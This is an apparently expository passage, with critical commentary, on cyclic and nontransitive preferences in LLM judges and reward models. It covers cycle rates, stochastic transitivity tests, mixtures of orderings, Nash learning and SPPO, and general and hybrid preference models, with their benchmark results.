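The order in which a judge sees the answers could also produce cycles. If the prompts followed the order in the illustration, each answer in a triple came first once and second once, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a cycle in every triple. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers in a separate test, accuracy changed by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama-4 and 2.0 for Gemini-2.5. The models rank the same way by cycle rate, but three models are too few to establish a connection.

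In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare all six pairs among four answers to each prompt, then recorded whether the verdicts contained a cycle. If every verdict were a coin toss, 62.5% of these sets of four would contain at least one cycle. The judges could also declare ties, which they did for about 8% of pairs. If those ties fell at random, the chance rate would be about 53%.

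| Judge | What the rate counts | Observed | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | testable triples | 4.7% | 33% to 50% |
| Llama-4 | testable triples | 12.2% | 33% to 50% |
| Gemini-2.5 | testable triples | 15.3% | 33% to 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | sets of four answers | 5.0% | about 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | sets of four answers | 8.2% | about 53% |

The judges tested on sets of four were more consistent than those tested on triples, although the two groups' rates look similar. Without ties, a set of four that contains a cycle has one or two circular triples out of four, so GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% means that between 1.3% and 2.5% of its triples were circular. A judge with a fixed ranking would reach the 5.0% rate by reversing about 1.7% of pairs at random, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by reversing about 2.9%.

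A judge can produce few cycles and still be inaccurate. With one of the prompts Liu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-32B agreed with the human choice in 85.7% of its verdicts, excluding ties, and 6.7% of its sets contained a cycle. If its errors had been independent and equally common on all pairs, about a third of the sets would have contained one. Most of its disagreements with people were therefore probably systematic, and a cycle count cannot detect systematic errors such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

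The wording of the prompt also changes the cycle rate. Across four prompts, Qwen3-32B's rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%, and the prompts that produced more cycles also produced higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, because a cautious prompt leads to more ties and leaves fewer verdicts that could form a cycle. Anyone comparing two judges' cycle rates should therefore account for their tie rates.

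### How the method of judging matters

If a judge rates each answer separately and the higher rating wins, the preferences cannot form a cycle, because the ratings rank the answers. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and Wang and colleagues compare several ways to turn two such distributions into a preference. One is to choose the answer with the higher average rating. Another is to choose the answer that would more often get the higher rating if we drew a rating for each at random from its distribution.

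These methods can give different results. Suppose the judge's ratings of answers A, B and C have the same distributions as the three utilities in the earlier nontransitive dice example. All three averages are 5, so the first method gives ties, while the second gives a majority cycle. Comparing the median ratings, which are 4, 6 and 5, ranks B first, then C, then A. The judge's output is the same in all three cases, so the cycle comes from the method of comparison.

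When the judge sees both answers together, the order of presentation matters again. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to judge pairs in both orders. Accuracy on one benchmark was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before choosing a verdict. Many verdicts must therefore have changed with the order, although the probabilities still contained information about which answer was better.

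Evaluations of chatbots often save money by comparing every model with one baseline instead of with every other model. According to Chawla and colleagues, Yi Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that judges' nontransitive preferences make the rankings depend on the baseline. Rankings can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. Suppose, as in the earlier preference matrix, that model A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each and B beats C with probability 0.95. B ranks above A when C is the baseline, but below A when B is the baseline.

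Win rates against a single baseline form one column of the preference matrix. Under SST, the better of two models does at least as well in every column, so no baseline can reverse their order. If SST fails and there are no ties, at least one baseline reverses the order of some pair. A ranking that depends on the baseline is therefore evidence against SST, but it does not show that there is a majority cycle.

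### Repeated choices by seven language models

Chawla and colleagues sampled each comparison repeatedly to estimate choice probabilities. They tested seven openly available models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. In two tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The car task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on human judgments about self-driving cars. In the other two, the models chose the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life.

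Each task has 1,225 pairs. The models were given every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, several times each. Each option had a random letter as its label, so that a model's bias toward a letter would not favor any item.

To measure violations of SST, Chawla and colleagues sort the three items of each triple by Borda score, best first. If the sorted items are i, j and k, the shortfall is

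max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

and the SST deficit is the average shortfall over all 19,600 triples. In the running example, with p_AB = 0.8 and p_BC = 0.7, the shortfall is 0.05 when p_AC is 0.75. When p_AC is 0.45 and the matrix is cyclic, it is 0.35.

The deficit does not count cycles, since a cycle with every step at 0.51 adds at most 0.02, less than many transitive triples add. It can also miss violations of SST. In the baseline example, B has the highest Borda score, so the sorted order is B, A, C and the shortfall is zero. But A beats C only 55% of the time, and SST requires at least 95%.

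Sampling error creates the opposite problem. Suppose the better item wins every pair with probability 0.7, which satisfies SST. Each of the three observed win rates in a triple is then equally likely to be the largest, but SST requires the best item's win rate against the worst to be at least as large as the other two. The sample therefore violates SST in about two-thirds of triples, however often we repeat each comparison. This makes the share of triples that violate SST hard to interpret on its own.

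This may matter for the rates that Chawla and colleagues give for the city task, where 42% of triples violate SST for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 40% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 12% for Gemma 4 31B. (Elsewhere they give DeepSeek's average on the same task as 5.7%, without explaining the difference.)

For their main test, they estimate how large the deficit would be if each model had a single ordering. They assume that p_ij depends only on the difference between the two items' Borda scores, and fit a nondecreasing function of that difference to the data. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted probabilities, with the same number of comparisons per pair as in the real data, and calculate the deficit of each. If almost none of the simulated deficits are as large as the real one, they reject the hypothesis of a single ordering.

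The test rejected a single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt wording and presentation order, and it rejected a single ordering in every one for which they publish results. In each cell below, the first number is the median amount by which the deficit exceeds its simulated average, in percentage points. The second is the effective number of orderings in their mixture model.

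| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 / 1.6 | 7.8 / 4.9 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 / 3.5 | 9.2 / 2.4 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 1.0 |
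| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 2.8 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 0.02 / 1.1 | not given / 3.0 |

### Whether the test rules out a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single global ordering can explain the models' choices, but violations of SST rule out only a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. Among their limitations, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

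They give one example in which the observed choice rates form a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They do not report how many triples form such cycles. The column labeled "MST" in their results table contains a cycle residual, which is unrelated to moderate stochastic transitivity (MST).

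The test also does not cover every case of a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. Consider ten items that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 6 for A, 4 for B, 0.5 for C, −0.5 for D and 0 for the other six. A beats B 88% of the time, and C beats D 73% of the time. But A and B both nearly always beat the other eight items, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.10, while those of C and D differ by 0.22. A function that rises with the Borda difference therefore cannot give A over B a higher probability than C over D. Chawla and colleagues justify their assumption with an approximation that works when the scores lie close together, but that condition is doubtful when a model is certain about many pairs.

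A poor fit need not cause a false rejection. The fitted matrix and any matrix from a single ordering of this kind both satisfy SST, so their deficits can differ only through sampling error. With 19,600 triples, however, even a small difference could be statistically significant. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess of 0.02 percentage points on the city task is significant but far too small to matter. Several models have an excess of eight or nine points on the Moral Machine, which is much harder to attribute to the approximation. Simulating data from known single orderings would show how often the test wrongly rejects them, but Chawla and colleagues report no such check.

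Their control for presentation order can itself create violations of transitivity. Within each condition, the item with the lower number in their list either always comes first or always comes second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and coming first adds 1 to an item's log-odds. If the lower number always comes first, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.56, item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.56, and item 3 beats item 1 with probability 0.62. The model's scores give a single ordering, but its choices form a majority cycle because the advantage of coming first is larger than the 0.75 gap between neighboring items and smaller than the 1.5 gap between items 1 and 3.

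Averaging the two orders removes this effect. In the example, item 3 then beats item 1 with probability 0.77, and the winner in each of the other two pairs wins with probability 0.64, so SST holds. If the position bonus is the same for every pair, averaging produces another score-difference model with a different link function.

The pooled data contain both orders in nearly equal numbers, so a position effect is less likely to explain the rejections there than those in the separate conditions. But the pooled data also mix the four wordings, and a model's scores may change with the wording. A stronger check would keep the wording fixed and average over the two orders.

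### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from several orderings, each internally consistent. They compare the model to a parliament whose members hold different views. For each choice, their mixture model draws one of up to five orderings, with fixed weights. With some probability the choice is a coin toss, and otherwise it follows a Bradley-Terry model for that ordering. The coin toss allows for cases where the language model refuses to choose and says it is picking at random.

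The effective number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of their weights. Two equally common orderings give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Values near five are doubtful because the mixture model allows at most five orderings, and in tests on simulated data it recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five. Four of the 28 fits also failed the convergence checks.

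Chawla and colleagues held out all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture generally predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The single model therefore misses a predictable pattern in those choices, but the pattern need not come from separate orderings. A low-rank model, or one that divides score gaps by distances, might predict the choices equally well.

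In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, although the separate conditions all showed significant violations of SST. On half-lives, for example, OLMo 3 7B had an excess of 7.7 percentage points and an effective number of 1.0. A single Bradley-Terry ordering satisfies SST even with coin tosses added, so a mixture of orderings does not explain the violations in these cases. One possible explanation is position effects that appear in the separate conditions but cancel in the pooled data.

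The fit also uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. Different mixtures can produce the same preference matrix, so the choice between them depends partly on the Bradley-Terry form and the assumptions about the weights.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to many people's choices on the Moral Machine. They found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, whose rank correlation was 0.68 with the first human ordering and about zero with the third. The weights describe shares of choices, so we can't tell from the fit whether 26% of people always favor those with high status or many people sometimes do. Chawla and colleagues do not report the SST test for the human data, so we can't compare the size of people's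 violations with the models'.

The factual tasks show that a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. Denver was the 19th largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, and the most common ordering places it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion". Finding several orderings on the Moral Machine therefore does not by itself show that each represents a moral outlook.

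### Filtering out the cycles

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as random measurement errors and remove them before training. Their method first puts the answers in order. At each step, it places any answer with no losses among those remaining next from the front, and any answer with no wins next from the back. If there is neither, it places the answer with the highest wins minus losses next from the front. It then discards every verdict that contradicts this order and sets each answer's reward to its wins minus its losses in the remaining verdicts. ELSPR, a 2025 method that Chawla and colleagues cite, also removes nontransitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

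If a set has no cycles, the filter drops no verdicts. Without ties, the rewards are then equivalent to win rates, because the training algorithm puts the rewards in each set on a common scale. The filter therefore changes training mainly through the sets that contain a cycle. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, then A, B and C have the same win rate. The filter ranks these three answers by dropping one of the three verdicts in the cycle, but which one it drops depends only on how the program breaks ties.

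In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method and measured how often its answers won on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Filtering averaged 52.9%, compared with 51.6% for plain win rates. Removing verdicts from the cycles at random averaged 51.6%, and HodgeRank, which fits scores to all the verdicts, averaged 52.5%. The standard deviation across runs was about one percentage point for each method.

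When a judge compares every pair and declares no ties, HodgeRank's scores are also equivalent to win rates. The 0.9-point gap between the two methods must therefore come from ties or chance, and the filter's advantage over win rates is only slightly larger. Filtering also beat win rates with each of four judge prompts, so it may provide a small gain. Such a gain would not prove that the discarded verdicts were mistakes, since a clearer ranking might help training even if it is partly arbitrary.

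Liu and colleagues also tested the filter on simulated verdicts. About 85% of the verdicts it discarded were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations started from a true ranking and added independent errors, so every cycle came from an error. The test shows that the filter works under those conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can have different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, and that the filter may then remove valid preferences.

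### Data that would separate error from plurality

Liu and colleagues attribute the observed choices to one consistent ranking plus noise, and Chawla and colleagues attribute them to several consistent rankings. The two accounts predict different results when the same judge labels the same pairs many times. Under the first, random errors cancel out, so cycles among the majority verdicts should become rarer. Under the second, a mixture of rankings that produces a majority cycle will keep producing it. The repetitions need to include both presentation orders and several wordings, because a judge set to give repeatable output will also repeat its mistakes.

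Experimenters cannot tell from repetition alone whether cycles come from several sets of values or from systematic error. Questions with known answers help, since a cycle in judgments about which city has more people must include a mistake. For answers without a known ranking, experimenters could ask the judge to apply one standard at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. If the cycles come from switching between standards, they should mostly disappear when the standard is fixed.

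Some cycles would rule out the mixture account too, because no mixture of rankings can produce true probabilities that add up to more than 2 around a loop of three. Chawla and colleagues could apply this test to their existing data. Asking a model several related questions in one conversation would provide further evidence. If the model draws an ordering once and keeps it for the whole conversation, its answers within it should be consistent with one another more often than answers from separate conversations.

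To find the source of a cycle in pooled human preferences, the data would need to record who gave each label. If each annotator's judgments are consistent but annotators rank the answers differently, the cycle comes from disagreement between them. If the same annotators make the same circular judgments twice, the cycle lies within individuals. With four answers to one prompt, each annotator would judge all six pairs twice, preferably some time apart. Using 240 annotators would be enough to detect a pooled cycle with steps of 0.6, and would require 2,880 labels for a single prompt.

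## Training experiments with models that allow cycles

A chat model trained on a scalar reward learns to give the answer with the highest score. If majority preferences form a cycle, a majority will prefer some other answer to whichever one the model gives. Several research groups therefore look for a mixture of answers that no opponent beats more than half the time, rather than a single best answer. Some have also built preference models that can represent cycles. These models learn artificial cycles perfectly and do slightly better than Bradley-Terry on some ordinary benchmarks. But a consistent ranking could get every question on those benchmarks right, so the gains are not evidence that representing cycles helps.

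### A preference matrix as a game

Suppose two players each choose an answer without seeing the other's choice, and the first player wins with probability p_ij if they choose i and j. One player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game. Its solution is the von Neumann winner, a mixed strategy that wins at least half the time against every answer. No strategy can guarantee more than half, because the opponent could copy it.

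If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution to the game is to always play it. There is often no Condorcet winner when a small panel ranks many responses. In that case, if there are no ties, the solution mixes at least three responses. Any single response would lose to some other response. A mixture of X and Y, where X beats Y, would lose to X, because it ties when it plays X and wins less than half the time when it plays Y.

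In the running example with p_AB = 0.8, p_BC = 0.7 and p_AC = 0.4, the solution is the mixture given earlier, with probability 1/3 on A, 1/6 on B and 1/2 on C. In any three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so the probabilities of C, A and B are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

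A Bradley-Terry model fit to equally sampled pairs ranks A first and B and C equal second. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, although C actually wins 60% of their comparisons. A chat model trained only to maximize this reward would always answer A, and an opponent that always answered C would beat it 60% of the time.

The mixture protects against the worst case but may not do well on average. Against an opponent who picks A, B and C equally often, always answering A wins 57% of the time, while the mixture wins 50%. Against any fixed opponent, each answer has a single score, its chance of beating that opponent, and the best response is the answer with the highest score. A mixture is an advantage only if the opponent can adapt. Chatbot users do not choose answers to beat the chatbot, so how useful this protection is remains debatable.

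Solving the game can also correct a fitted reward's ranking when there is no cycle. In the earlier matrix, where A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each and B beats C with probability 0.95, the fitted reward ranks B first, but the solution to the game is A, however many near-copies of C there are.

### Nash learning and self-play

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this game to language models. It starts from an estimate of p(y ≻ y′), the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for a given prompt. Developers can train a model on annotators' comparisons to provide this estimate, or they can ask a language model to judge. They then look for a chat model π that solves the game when each move is an answer sampled from the model. In the version that Pásztor and colleagues describe, π tries to maximize the following quantity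 and its opponent π′ tries to minimize it:

p(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

The first term is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. The other two terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which penalize each player for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the chat model before this training. The constant τ sets how strong the penalty is.

If τ is positive, the game has exactly one solution. Both players then use the same model π*, which satisfies

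π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The penalty can change which answer is most common. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability in the worked example. With τ = 0.01, the solution is 35.2% A, 16.1% B and 48.7% C, close to the mixture without a penalty. With τ = 0.1, it is 43.7% A, 19.6% B and 36.6% C.

Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides. Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed this kind of self-play for preference learning in 2024. Yue Wu and colleagues' SPPO, from the same year, is a related method that works in rounds:

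1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have the preference model compare each answer with the whole sample, and average the results to estimate its win rate against the current model.
3. Train the model so that the logarithm of each answer's probability changes by η times its win rate minus one half, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat with the new model as the opponent.

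In the worked example, if all three answers start with equal probability, A has the highest win rate and becomes more common. This favors C, which beats A. As C becomes more common, B gains, and then A again. With small steps and no penalty, the probabilities circle the solution without settling there, although their average over many rounds approaches it.

Switching to the best response in each round would be even less stable. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, derive a smoother update for models that generate images from text. In terms of the step size η, the next model is proportional to

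π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)),

where π_t is the current model. The middle factor keeps the new model close to the current one, and the first pulls it toward the reference. If the steps are small enough, this pull dampens the circling and the model settles at π*.

In practice, Hu and colleagues sample pairs of images from the current model, record which one the judge prefers, and apply a logistic loss to the difference between the two images' implied scores. This avoids estimating the win rates. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, although they present the method as free of the Bradley-Terry assumption. If training could set every image's score freely, each round's scores would rank the images by their win rates against the current model, as in the weighted Borda result. The method can still follow a cycle because it fits new scores to fresh samples every round. A developer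 who keeps retraining an ordinary reward model on the chat model's latest answers should therefore get some of the same benefit.

### The general preference model

One way to represent cycles is to give a language model both answers at once and train it to predict the winner. Comparing 100 answers with each other would then require processing 4,950 pairs, and the prediction could depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with a low-rank model like Lee and Chen's, in which each pair of coordinates adds a term a_i b_j − b_i a_j to the log-odds that i beats j. A language model processes each answer once and outputs its coordinates as a vector. The log-odds are skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the answers only flips the sign, so their order cannot affect the prediction.

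Two coordinates per answer are enough to represent any matrix of preferences among three answers, as long as the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the worked example, A can be (1, 0), B can be (0, 1.39) and C can be (−0.61, −0.41). These give log-odds of 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same form can represent any matrix of log-odds with enough coordinates.

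Their main implementation is more restrictive, because it scales every vector to length one and multiplies each pair of coordinates by a weight that depends on the prompt. With two coordinates, the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between two vectors. This two-coordinate version can reproduce a three-answer cycle only if each step's log-odds are less than the sum of the other two. The worked example fails this condition because 1.39 is more than 0.85 + 0.41, so it needs four coordinates. The two-coordinate version can also only approximate a Bradley-Terry model.

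Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of answers that would form a cycle if different criteria decided different comparisons, and labeled the pairs accordingly. No annotator expressed these cycles. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 instances each, the general preference model got every comparison right, while Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%.

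Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but the highest score a Bradley-Terry model could get is 66.7%, because any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models came within about five points of that limit. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the models trained for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and every set of answers was a cycle. Even if the test pairs were new, a model that had learned two steps of a three-answer cycle could infer the third. The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not whether it would also predict cycles where preferences are transitive.

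Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry and general preference models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. With Gemma-2B, a small language model, as the base, Bradley-Terry scored 74.9% and the best general preference model scored 82.3%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 90.6% and 91.9%.

The large gain with Gemma-2B was much smaller when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their general preference models with two and four coordinates scored about 81%, close to the 80.3% and 80.4% that Zhang and colleagues had found. But their Bradley-Terry model scored 79.8%, about five points more than Zhang and colleagues' version, so the lead of the general preference models over it fell from about 5.5 points to just over one. This may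 be because Huang and colleagues divided the scores by the same constant, 0.1, in every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues list this setting only for the general preference model.

Zhang and colleagues then used the preference models to train a chat model, Llama 3 8B, for three rounds. They used SPPO and their own variant, GPO, which replaces the win rate with the average log-odds of winning. With a Bradley-Terry model, GPO is ordinary reward maximization, because an answer's average log-odds against any opponent equal its reward minus a constant. The researchers measured how often the trained models' answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives Bradley-Terry first and the general preference model second. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

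| Base of preference model, training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Extra length with general preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 17% |
| Gemma-2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 65% |

In all four comparisons, the general preference model had the higher raw win rate and Bradley-Terry had the higher length-controlled win rate. Bradley-Terry also had the higher length-controlled rate with GPT-4o mini as judge, though by only 0.1 points in one comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the longer answers may cover more of what a prompt asks for. The general preference model may instead have learned to favor length. When they adjusted the training for length, the length-controlled rates after one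 round were nearly the same, at 45.55% for the general preference model and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry.

### A hybrid of scores and cycles

Huang and colleagues add a scalar reward to the general preference model. In their hybrid reward-cyclic model, the log-odds that i beats j are r_i − r_j plus a skew-symmetric term computed from the answers' vectors. This resembles splitting the log-odds into score differences and a cyclic remainder. The match is exact only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" term probably also captures part of the ranking.

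They argue that a general preference model has difficulty representing a dominant response, one that beats every member of a cycle. With two coordinates, the model cannot do so, because a response beats only those whose vectors lie within a half-turn on one side of its own, and the vectors of a cycle go all the way around the circle. With four coordinates, it can, because the first two can represent the cycle and the other two the dominance.

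They also claim in their theorem that, however many coordinates the model has, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant response. The proof places the members of a cycle at the same angles in every pair of coordinates and shows that no other vector can beat all of them, but this rules out only that arrangement of the vectors. Their four-coordinate construction, suitably scaled, gives the same cycle with the same probabilities and has room for a dominant response. The claim can hold for more complicated cyclic matrices that need every available coordinate, if the model has to match their exact probabilities. If the model only has to predict the correct winner at each step of a single cycle, four coordinates are always enough.

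A separate reward makes a dominant response simpler to represent, because raising its reward far enough makes it preferred to every response in a cycle. The implementation, however, caps the reward at a fixed value. On artificial data with a dominant response and a cycle, the hybrid model learned the dominant response faster than a four-coordinate general preference model and reached a higher final accuracy.

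The main test was RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 coordinates plus reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 coordinates plus reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

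With Gemma-2B, the best hybrid scores 1.23 points higher than the best general preference model and 1.70 points higher than Bradley-Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, Bradley-Terry scores slightly higher than both general preference models but 0.85 points lower than the best hybrid.

These differences are small for a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six unequal categories, which gives the average for Gemma-2B a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same prompts may reduce the uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues report only one result per model. They single out the hybrid's results on the Ties category, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers each. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid scores 74.51% there and Bradley-Terry scores 73.53%, a difference of one prompt.

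Huang and colleagues also trained a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using SPPO and a variant called DSPPO. DSPPO gives the scalar reward extra weight in early rounds and phases in the cyclic term. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Each table cell gives two results, the first with a preference model based on Gemma-2B and the second with one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

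| Preference model, training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% |
| General preference, SPPO | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% |

The hybrid with DSPPO has the best result in every column, but its lead over Bradley-Terry is much smaller when the preference model is based on the stronger Llama 3.1 8B. The hybrid and Bradley-Terry are level on AlpacaEval when both use that base model and are trained with SPPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the hybrid with DSPPO scores 7.86 out of 10, below Bradley-Terry's 7.99 and the untrained model's 8.07.

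### Where the gains come from

RewardBench has one better and one worse answer per prompt, so it contains no cycles. In RewardBench 2, correct answers should rank above incorrect ones, which is also a transitive pattern. A scalar reward could get every prompt right on both benchmarks, so the gains there must come from some difference between the models other than the ability to represent cycles.

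The extra weights are unlikely to explain the gains, since each additional coordinate adds about 2,000 weights to Gemma-2B, which has more than two billion. Pairwise input cannot explain them either, because the general preference model and the hybrid both process each answer separately. More plausibly, the new output layers change how training proceeds, for instance by limiting the size of the scores or letting their scale vary with the prompt.

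The ablations give this some support. When Huang and colleagues removed the prompt-dependent weights from the two-coordinate hybrid with Gemma-2B, its score fell by 1.14 points to 56.49%, almost level with the general preference model's 56.40%. But with Llama 3.1 8B and four coordinates, removing these weights raised the score by 0.37 points, and removing the length-one constraint raised it by 0.58. Because the effects change direction, they may be largely noise. In Zhang and colleagues' two-coordinate models, removing the length-one constraint also had mixed effects, raising the Gemma-2B score by 1.5 points and lowering the Llama 3.1 8B score by 0.6.

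Most of the improvement in the chat models comes from the training loop. On Arena-Hard, training with the preference model based on Gemma-2B raised the score by 16.9 points, while SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward raised it by 11.0. With the preference model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 14.8 points, compared with 13.8 for the Bradley-Terry reward.

The schedule in DSPPO is also informative. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the Llama 3.1 8B preference model, this schedule reached 41.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% when both parts kept their full weight. Reversing it, so that training started with the cyclic term alone, gave 38.7%. (Pushing the weights further in the original direction, which makes the cyclic weight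 negative at first, gave 40.2%.)

Huang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of learning the general ranking before the finer distinctions. But the results are also consistent with the cyclic term contributing little or doing harm. Training on the hybrid's reward alone for all three rounds would help decide between these explanations, but they do not report that experiment.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a fixed model's answers, so they also do not test whether any opponent can beat the trained model more than half the time, which a Nash solution rules out. As in the worked example, always giving one good answer can beat a fixed opponent more often than the Nash mixture does. A better test would train a new opponent against each finished chat model and measure how often the opponent wins, but neither group reports such a test.

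The convergence theorems do not fill this gap. Both groups prove that the average of the models from T rounds approaches a solution at a rate of 1/√T, but in their experiments they ran three rounds and tested each round's model instead of the average.

An easier check would be to count the cycles that a trained preference model predicts among real answers. Huang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt for SPPO, which gives ten triples per prompt. If the model predicted cycles in almost none of these triples, the ability to represent cycles could hardly explain the gains. If it predicted many, annotators could label those triples repeatedly to find out whether the cycles are real.

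### Keeping a single score

A scalar reward has practical advantages even if some preferences are cyclic. The model reads each answer once, and the resulting ranking makes it easy to choose the best of 100 samples or show users an ordered list. The general preference model also reads each answer only once, so a scalar reward saves computation mainly compared with models that read both answers together. But when the general preference model's predictions are cyclic, someone still has to decide how to turn them into a choice.

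A chatbot that follows a Nash mixture can give the same user different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues point out that this randomness can be undesirable where reliability matters. They also argue that training against a changing opponent can slow convergence.

The harm from keeping a scalar reward depends on how often it picks the wrong answer. Language model judges produce few circular verdicts, and nobody has shown how common majority cycles are in people's preferences between answers. The stronger argument against a fitted reward may be that when strong stochastic transitivity (SST) fails, it can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer even without a cycle. Developers might correct this by fitting the score differently, for example by training on majority verdicts, while still ranking all answers in a single order.

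Pásztor and colleagues propose a different game, in which a Leader gives an answer and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader therefore looks for the answer that does best in its worst comparison. Without penalties for leaving the reference model, this game always has a solution in which the Leader gives one fixed answer. With positive penalties for both players, the solution is unique, but the Leader's answers are again partly random.

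The table compares the three approaches without penalties. In its second row, 40% of people rank the answers A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B.

| Preferences | Highest fitted reward | Nash mixture | Leader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, p_AC = 0.4 | A | A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 | A |
| Three groups of 40%, 35% and 25% | B | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A |
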